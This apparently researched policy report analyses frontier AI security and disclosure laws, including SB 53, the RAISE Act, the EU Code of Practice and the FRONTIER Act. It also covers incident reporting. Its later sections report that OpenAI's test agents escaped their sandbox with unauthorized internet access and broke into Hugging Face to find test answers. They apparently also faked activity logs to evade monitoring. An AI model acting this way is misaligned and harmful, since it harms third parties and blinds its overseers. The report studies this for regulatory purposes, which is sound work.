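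A March 2025 draft of the Code set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final version lets each company set its own security goal within limits, so its strictness depends on how regulators interpret those limits. For example, Anthropic's standard excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. It falls short if the Code's "insider threats" include an engineer with standing access to the machines that run the model, but it may be enough if they include only ordinary employees.

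### The European Commission's first requests

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, and used it within weeks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about their safety and security measures and how they train their models. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving AI models.

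The Commission did not name the recipients of its requests. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that officials left out some providers because they had already been in close dialogue with them. The Commission may therefore know more about those companies, but outsiders can't tell which providers it has formally questioned.

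A company that ignores such a request or answers misleadingly risks a fine, which gives the Commission more leverage than a journalist or a voluntary survey has. It is less certain that the Commission can judge the answers. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of the 140 staff at its AI Office worked on AI safety. If all 40 only read replies, there would be about one person for each company. One person could notice a missing policy but probably could not establish whether a developer could withstand an attack by a state.

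### Proposals for binding standards in the United States

American attempts to set a standard have fared worse. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to protect their models with reasonable security measures appropriate to the risks, including those from sophisticated attackers. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that restricted exports of the most advanced closed model weights and set security conditions for foreign data centers that held them. In May, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

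Government purchasing is a narrower way to set security standards. The defense authorization act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI systems it buys and to put them in its contracts. These requirements could influence any developer that wants military business, but a company can avoid them by not selling to the Pentagon.

Some former officials want AI companies to have a broader security duty. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do "a lot more" on security and should be required to. Rosen argues that the government should also share expertise and classified threat assessments. Companies can hardly prepare for attack methods that only intelligence agencies know about.

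Developers tend to prefer industry-written standards. According to Borak's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (2026), Google DeepMind and Anthropic argue that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could address cybersecurity risks without a race to the bottom. They are right that companies know the technical details best and can revise a practice faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But a company can also weaken its own standards, as Anthropic did in 2025.

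Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it promises to adopt alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, automate AI research, or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic won't commit to this unilaterally because less careful rivals might overtake a company that paused to improve its security. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company's own security targets are public goals and "no hard commitments".

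The second of these thresholds may be close. METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's research, though this doesn't measure the threshold directly because faster research doesn't translate fully into faster progress. Still, a company at or below SL3 would have little time to reach SL4 if the trend continued. Anthropic's argument about rivals is also a good argument for a law, which would impose the burden on Anthropic and its rivals at once.

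### Cost and slower research

Isolated networks, vetted suppliers and restricted access cost money and make researchers less productive. A developer may reasonably ask whether they are worth it.

Suppose a company leads its rivals by six months, and stronger security would slow its research by 10%. It would lose 1.2 months of progress over a year, while a theft would erase its entire lead. If the company cared only about protecting that lead, the measures would be worth adopting only if they cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. A company that put the chance at 10% would therefore decline. But most of the harm from a catastrophic misuse of stolen weights would fall on other people, and the company isn't counting that harm. Harm to others is the usual reason for regulating a dangerous industry, and it applies even if every developer estimates its own risk correctly.

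A related objection is that a determined state will get in anyway. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency, which has far more experience guarding secrets than any AI company. Laws can't guarantee perfect protection, but they can make theft slower, more expensive and easier to detect. They can also reduce the number of capable attackers, since fewer can mount an operation that takes a thousand people than one that takes ten.

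Stronger security can also worsen the secrecy that Kokotajlo warns about, because fewer employees may be able to examine a model. But a security standard could restrict who can copy a model without restricting who can study its behavior, and his proposal already exempts weights and code from disclosure.

### Open-weight models and imitation

Many developers, especially in China, publish their models' weights. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in May 2026 that the best of these open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. If an equivalent model will soon be free to download, securing a closed one seems to restrict access to its capabilities for only a few months. The gap may be smaller on some tasks. CBS News reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, claims its open model Kimi K3 outperformed Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

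Competitors can also imitate a closed model without stealing it, by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies accused six Chinese firms in September of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Developers can block suspicious accounts, but Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign firms also buy records of other people's conversations, which makes distillation hard to stop.

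The objection is correct about capabilities that open models already have, because securing closed weights does nothing about them. The Code of Practice accordingly exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is openly downloadable. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that open-weight models did worse than the company's strongest models in simulated intelligence and weapons tasks but often still reached levels it found concerning. Banning open weights would also do harm, as more than 70 companies argued in a July letter, because defenders need capable models too. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the attack on it after the safeguards of closed models blocked its work.

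For the most advanced models, though, a few months can matter a lot. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, its developer can use the time before others catch up to help fix them. Someone who stole the model on the first day could exploit the flaws before they were fixed. Four months would also matter more if AI were speeding up research, because at twice the usual pace they would bring eight months of ordinary progress.

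The four-month estimate also compares only publicly available models, but developers keep some of their strongest models in-house. If a company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matched it four months after release, someone who stole it on the first day of internal use would have it seven months before the open model caught up. Outsiders can't distill a model they can't access, so stealing the weights may be the quickest way to obtain it. Weight security therefore matters most for models that companies have finished training but not released, which are also the models the public knows least about.

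## What disclosure laws require

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models would have controlled what developers did as well as what they disclosed. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists SB 1047's most disputed provisions. Developers would have needed safety and security measures and a way to shut a model down completely before training it, as well as an outside audit every year. Penalties could have reached 10% of the model's computing costs for a first violation and 30% for a repeat.

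Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He then asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. Their June 2025 report first set out the "trust but verify" approach that the Carnegie report later examined. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on the experts' report.

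SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before the bill passed, lists the changes made to win over opponents. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also let developers send their risk assessments of internal models to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. Anthropic supported the bill, while some technology trade groups still opposed it. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026.

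### Which companies SB 53 covers

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations counts those used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning and other major changes, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute. The law covers a company as soon as it starts training a model of that size. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 7,900 years to reach the threshold, and 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months.

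Most of the duties apply only if the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A new company that raised $3 billion and trained a frontier model but had not yet sold anything would be exempt from them. Legislators wanted to spare small firms, and revenue is easy to measure, but a model can be dangerous before it has any customers.

Computing power is an imperfect test too. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it, so a future model could match today's strongest and still fall below the threshold. Companies also rarely publish how much they used, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the law covers a given model. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, but only the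 legislature can change the definitions.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk narrows the subject further, because the deaths or damage must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user. An attack on a power grid in which a hacker directed the model through every step would seem to fall outside this definition, however much damage it did. Job losses also fall outside it.

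### What a safety framework must describe

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. It must explain which capabilities it treats as signs that a model may be too dangerous, what safeguards it applies when a model has them, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe how it uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights, responds to critical safety incidents and makes sure its staff follow the framework.

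The remaining subjects are how the developer takes account of national, international and industry standards, when it updates the framework, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The last explicitly includes the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The statute sets no minimum for any of these. For example, a developer has to say what level of biological capability it considers dangerous, but it can choose the level. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could comply by stating that it uses no outside evaluators.

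### Rules that developers write for themselves

SB 53 gives these frameworks legal force by requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with," and publish its framework. A developer that breaks a rule in its own framework violates the law, even if nobody is hurt and even if the statute contains no such rule. For example, if a company's framework requires a safety committee to approve every release, the state can sue the company for releasing a model without that approval. A competitor whose framework doesn't mention a committee could legally do the same.

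California has taken the same approach to privacy since 2004, requiring commercial websites that collect Californians' personal data to post a privacy policy and follow it. Many privacy policies are long and vague, and few people read them, but regulators can enforce a written promise. In 2012 Facebook settled federal charges that it had deceived users by breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. The federal government brought that case under a different law, and a $1 million penalty would have been a much weaker deterrent.

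The main advantage of letting developers write the rules is that legislators don't have to guess which tests will matter in two years. A statute that named particular tests might soon require companies to run useless ones. A company can revise its framework as soon as it learns of a better test, and the state can learn by comparing what different companies do.

But a company can just as easily weaken its framework. If it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. Read literally, the statute would let a company relax a testing rule, release a model the next day and publish its justification four weeks later. If a large developer's framework includes a pledge to pause development, the developer can still remove the pledge, but it now has to explain why.

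Developers also have a reason to write vague frameworks from the start, because a precise promise is easier to break. The law counters this a little by forbidding frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The ban isn't limited to official filings, so it could also apply to an executive's claims in an interview. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Because vague statements are often hard to prove false, the ban is better at deterring lies than at getting developers to give details.

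### What a transparency report must contain

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic contents are easy to provide but don't show whether the model is dangerous. They include the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

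Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their framework. They can put this in a system card, as the main developers were mostly doing already. The law therefore has the most effect on companies that would otherwise publish late or not at all, and the least on a company like Anthropic, whose cards go far beyond the minimum.

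If SB 53 had been in force in 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the computing threshold, Google couldn't have excused its late model card just by calling the model "experimental", because the duty to publish begins when a company makes a model available to others for use. Google might have argued that it was sharing the model mainly for evaluation, which the law exempts, but that would be hard to defend for a product open to the public. xAI's six-week delay in publishing a card for Grok 4 would have raised the same problem.

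OpenAI said it didn't publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because the model wasn't a frontier model. Under a law that defines frontier models by computing power, whether GPT-4.1 qualified would have depended on how much was used to develop it, not on OpenAI's opinion of its abilities. Outsiders would still have had to take the company's word for the amount.

Google's "very minor" adjustments to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last safety tests are a harder case. A modified model needs a new report only if the modification is substantial, and the company explains in its framework how it decides what counts as substantial. The developer therefore has considerable influence over when it has to report again.

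### What only the state sees

SB 53 doesn't require a company to publish a transparency report on a model it never releases. It does require large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to the office in writing.

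The internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists can't request them, and the office must limit access to staff who need to see them. The office will publish yearly statistics on critical safety incidents, but the statute doesn't require it to publish equivalent statistics on the summaries.

The state also receives only a summary of whatever assessments the company has made. A company that assessed its internal models superficially would have little to send. It would break the law only if its framework promised something more thorough or if its summary were misleading.

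Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No official automatically receives that version, so a regulator who suspected a company of hiding an embarrassing test result as a trade secret would first have to obtain it.

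Penalties under SB 53 depend on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for them. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation equals about 18 hours of revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that published no transparency report would violate the law without owing a penalty under it.

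SB 53's penalty is too small to deter a large company by itself if breaking the law is profitable. It may still matter because a lawsuit would embarrass the company, could reveal internal documents and might worry investors. The law doesn't give any official the power to stop a release.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a tougher bill than California's SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, that version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators rewrite it. The amended act drops the ban, reduces the penalties and follows SB 53 closely. It also creates an office in the state's Department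 of Financial Services that can write regulations, so the state could require more detail without passing another law.

Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. Ziosi and her co-authors count its framework among those that SB 53 inspired. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill described below, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "closely related".

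The EU's AI Act covers more models and relies more on a regulator. It has no revenue test, and it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its Code of Practice also lists harmful manipulation of people among the risks to assess, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The table compares these laws with SB 53 and the federal bill but leaves out incident reports.

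| Law | Who it covers | What the public sees | What the authorities receive | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Framework, and a report on each new model by its release | Summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months | $1 million per violation |
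| New York RAISE Act as amended, in force from January 2027 | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Framework, and a report on each new model by its release | Registration with the new office | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Presumed above 10^25 operations, at any revenue | Summary of training data, and summaries of safety documents where needed to assess or reduce risk | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold, the full framework, and a full report on each model, normally by its release | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
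| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text, not enacted | Above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Framework, a report on each new model by its release, and a redacted yearly audit | Unredacted copies of redacted publications, quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, and registration | $1 million per violation per day |

In the European model report, a developer that follows the Code must summarize its test results and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and why it decided to go ahead. Because the report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, it can contain details that would be unsafe to publish. The public may see less of it than of an American system card, since the Code requires companies to publish summaries only as far as this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

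European penalties are also much larger. A company with €20 billion in yearly revenue could owe up to €600 million, and the Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The European approach should therefore give regulators more useful information than SB 53 does, if the AI Office has enough capable staff to read and question the reports, but it may not do the same for voters.

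### The FRONTIER Act

No federal law requires frontier developers to publish frameworks or transparency reports. The most detailed proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill preempting state AI laws, according to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan said the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft.

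In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take office in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, copies much of SB 53, including its requirement that large developers comply with their own frameworks. The most important difference is that developers would no longer have complete freedom over what those frameworks contain. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them every year. A company that stated it had no outside evaluators, or set its danger thresholds absurdly high,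 could then be in violation.

The bill would fix several other weaknesses of SB 53. The under secretary would receive an unredacted copy of anything a developer redacted. Large developers would have to register, and the government would publish the list, so outsiders would know which companies the law covers. The definition of catastrophic risk would include help with a cyber weapon, which should cover a hacker who directs a model himself. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation, so publishing a report 30 days late could cost a developer $30 million. Very large developers would also need a licensed outside organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

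In some respects the bill is weaker than California's law. It bans false statements only in transparency reports, and only if the developer makes them knowingly. It lets companies redact information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", a phrase broad enough to cover many of the safeguards readers would want to judge. A developer could postpone a public report if it released a model confidentially for security reasons, as long as it sent the report to the under secretary. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold, but only Congress could lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing.

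### The power to stop a model

One section of the FRONTIER Act goes well beyond disclosure. If the secretary of commerce found that a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", he could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. He could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and he could renew it only with new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

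A developer could demand a hearing at the Commerce Department within days, but it couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order followed, except on constitutional grounds. The government would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Congressional committees would hear of a provisional order within three days, but the public might not learn for weeks that the government had considered a model an imminent danger.

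The section would also limit the government. Federal officials, including the president, could legally restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this section. An administration that wanted to use such a risk as a pretext to punish a disfavored company would have to follow the bill's procedure and eventually defend its reasons to a judge.

Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill, with a narrower power that would let the government seek a court order against a model. Requiring a judge's approval first better protects developers from a mistaken or politically motivated order. Letting the secretary act first is faster, which could matter a great deal if a model were already attacking other companies' systems. Courts can issue emergency orders within hours, though, so the delay may be small if the government has its evidence ready. Either power depends on the government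 learning of the danger in time, and for an internal model it would have to rely largely on what the developer reports.

### The cost of compliance

Critics of SB 53 argued that it would burden developers and slow innovation. The direct cost is probably small for the companies with the heaviest duties. If compliance took 20 employees who each cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $10 million, which is 2% of revenue for a company just over California's threshold and 0.05% for one with $20 billion in revenue. The added cost is lower for developers that already publish frameworks and system cards. Anthropic published system cards for at least two releases in September 2026 alone, so reporting evidently doesn't prevent it from releasing models often.

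Legal caution may burden companies more than the paperwork does. If a company faces penalties for breaking its own framework, its lawyers will want to review the framework and every report, and engineers may have to wait for those reviews. A badly designed rule could also make safety staff document old tests when they should be developing new ones. SB 53 limits this danger by letting companies choose their tests, but federal minimum requirements could increase it.

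Supporters of the FRONTIER Act emphasize how few companies it covers. Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin says in a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that it focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. Its spending test would include some companies that the revenue test in California's SB 53 excludes. A developer that spent $2 billion and earned $100 million over three years would be large under the federal bill but not under SB 53. However, a developer that spent $20 billion and earned nothing would not be large under the federal bill, because it requires both high spending and some revenue.

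### Whether federal law should replace state laws

The technology industry has wanted a federal law to override state AI laws for some time but has had little success in Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

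But an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued this throughout the dispute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order may still influence states that want to avoid a lawsuit or keep their funding. Congress can preempt state law much more reliably, so the wording of its bills matters more.

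The June draft would have restricted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could override all three state frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower in subject but has no end date. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they manage that risk, and incident reporting. States could still pass general laws that don't target AI developers, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children, and rules for state governments' own use of AI.

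"New" here could mean obligations that a state adds after the federal law passes, or any obligation that federal law doesn't already impose. Trahan's office described the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so the sponsors apparently meant it to cover existing laws.

The clause's incident-reporting part covers any AI model, so states might be unable to require reports even from smaller developers that the federal bill doesn't regulate. But the list of state requirements the clause blocks doesn't include a ban on releasing dangerous models or a minimum standard for protecting model weights. Read literally, the bill would stop a state from making a developer describe its safety practices but might still let the state dictate some of them. A court could read the clause more broadly, but developers who want a single set of rules might not get one.

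Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued for a national standard at a debate on December 1. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers warned states could define AI products differently and impose conflicting duties, with especially heavy costs for small businesses. He cited online safety laws, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do so.

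That argument is weak against the existing frontier laws. California and New York use the same thresholds and require nearly the same documents, so a company can write one framework for both, and neither state applies its main duties to small businesses. Schruers's association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers all state AI laws, so it provides almost no evidence of what three disclosure laws cost. The argument would be stronger if 20 states passed frontier laws with different definitions and deadlines.

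There is also a democratic argument for a national standard. Frontier models are available nationwide, so California's rules affect all Americans, although only about one in nine lives there. The federal government also has intelligence agencies that can assess threats states cannot. SB 53 reflects part of this reasoning on a smaller scale, since it bars California's cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

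Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose bill died after the White House opposed it, argued at the same debate that states should be able to test different approaches and give Congress examples to follow. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but objected to freezing state law, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." In June he had joined 202 other state lawmakers in opposing the draft's three-year freeze, Broadband Breakfast reports. His objection applies even more strongly to a clause with no end date, because states could not act if the federal rules became outdated and Congress failed to revise them.

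States have so far experimented less than this argument suggests. New York dropped its most distinctive provisions and copied California's, which makes compliance easier but gives legislators less evidence about what works. The stronger argument for keeping state laws is that they already exist, while a federal replacement would take time. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would not have to publish a federal framework until at least a year after enactment. The preemption clause has no such delay, so state duties could lapse before the federal ones began.

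Since the election, Trahan has proposed changing the clause. On November 19, Targeted News Service carried her announcement of a new summary, with the full text to follow. Under this version, states could keep or pass laws more protective than the federal one, which would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that it would also require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

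A federal floor would guarantee a minimum in every state and protect SB 53 wherever it is stricter. But it would give developers less of the uniformity that attracted them to preemption, and Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. Courts might also struggle to decide which law is more protective. For example, SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk more broadly than the July bill, but the July bill has larger penalties and sets minimum standards for frameworks. A court might strike down SB 53 if it compared the laws as a whole, but if it compared them provision by provision, developers would have to follow parts of both.

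## Incident reporting, tested on the events of 2026

An incident report covers something that has already gone wrong, whereas frameworks and system cards cover a developer's plans and test results. If an AI agent is inside another company's systems, a prompt report helps that company shut it out. A report can also warn others, such as developers who test their models in a similar way and could have the same accident. As reports accumulate, they show whether incidents are becoming more common or more serious.

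Each purpose requires different timing and content. To contain an attack, the developer has to tell the victim within hours, even if it doesn't know much yet. A warning to other companies can come a little later, but it has to include enough detail for them to act on. A record can wait for months, as long as the reports are complete and cover the same kinds of events. California's legislators were thinking mainly of what officials need to know when they passed SB 53, and wrote that timely reports would let the government monitor emerging risks and respond to them.

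### What California counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report any "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models. The statute, as archived by AGORA, lists four kinds:

1. Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or unauthorized changes to them or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes.
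3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The standard report goes to California's Office of Emergency Services and can be very short. It includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description of the event and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later, so it has no good reason to wait until it knows everything.

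The public doesn't see these reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the list doesn't include other AI developers or the company under attack. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies. These rules could give officials a useful record, but they do little to warn anyone outside government.

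### Who knew what during the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking problems in a closed environment. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers.

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that some agents had internet access the company hadn't allowed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but that on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after the agents had crashed an internal service, the security team opened an investigation, closed some of the gaps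 and allowed testing to resume. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of that response didn't know that the message board existed or what it meant.

The main intrusion began on July 11. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and told the public on July 16. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that an autonomous AI system carried out the attack, but that the company didn't know which model the system used. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

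OpenAI didn't yet know its own agents were responsible. It noticed unusual activity in its systems on July 19 and connected this to Hugging Face the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced its responsibility on July 21, five days after the public learned of the attack.

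In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. On August 26 it published a 37-page technical report. Fortune (2026) notes that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, released a 91-page analysis the same day, although OpenAI had limited what they could examine.

### Applying California's definition

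Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Most of the definition supports his conclusion.

OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents, but SB 53's provisions on model weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that anyone was hurt. According to the online summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, legislators added the injury condition in late amendments. Without it, the provision on loss of control would very likely have covered the incident.

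The incident also falls short of catastrophic harm, although a cyberattack by models that had evaded their developer's control was the right type of event. There is no sign of casualties, so the damage would have had to exceed $1 billion, and neither company has described losses near that scale. The law excludes lost equity value, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, so a fall in share prices wouldn't count.

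It is harder to say whether the provision on deception applies. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. However, the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI's test measured whether models could exploit software flaws, not whether they would falsify logs. Some of the earlier misbehavior also happened during training rather than evaluation.

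Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the deception would have had to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which suggests that it met this standard. A company lawyer could reply that agents cheating on a test is very different from agents killing 50 people. The state's conclusion is therefore defensible, but less obvious than the lack of injuries makes it seem.

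A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The principle is sensible, because AI companies also suffer ordinary break-ins that reveal nothing about their models. But it is a weak defense of the result in this case, because the Hugging Face incident involved both AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, which legislators named among the dangers that led them to pass the law.

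### Whether the vetoed bill would have covered it

Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because the bill had several possible triggers. It would have required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours. Such incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls.

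Wiener is probably right. Under SB 1047, an incident could be reportable without anyone being hurt, and OpenAI's agents did act on their own after the company's controls failed. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a mass-casualty attack or similar harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection as under SB 53's deception provision. SB 1047 also required an annual outside audit, which might have found the weak controls before July or missed them, as OpenAI's own staff did.

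Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, was less satisfied, saying at the August hearing that no frontier company had met the law's incident-reporting thresholds when it passed and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

### When the deadline would have started

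SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident from when it "discovers" it, but the statute doesn't define that word or specify whose knowledge counts. An engineer may notice something strange weeks before an executive understands it. The table below shows when a report would have been due if SB 53 had covered this incident, counting from four possible starting dates. It also shows the due dates under a 48-hour limit, which a panel of experts recommended to Newsom in November, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

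| What OpenAI had noticed | Due within 15 days | Due within 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a message board and forbidden internet access | Mid-June | By early June |
| June 27: an alert about suspicious activity | July 12 | June 29 |
| July 5: an investigation after the crash | July 20 | July 7 |
| July 20: the link to Hugging Face | August 4 | July 22 |

If discovery means learning of the break-in at Hugging Face, the 15-day deadline fell two weeks after OpenAI had told the public, so a duty to report would have added almost nothing. If the earlier signs count as discovery, the length of the deadline matters a great deal, because a 48-hour limit starting on any of the first three dates would have required a report before the attack.

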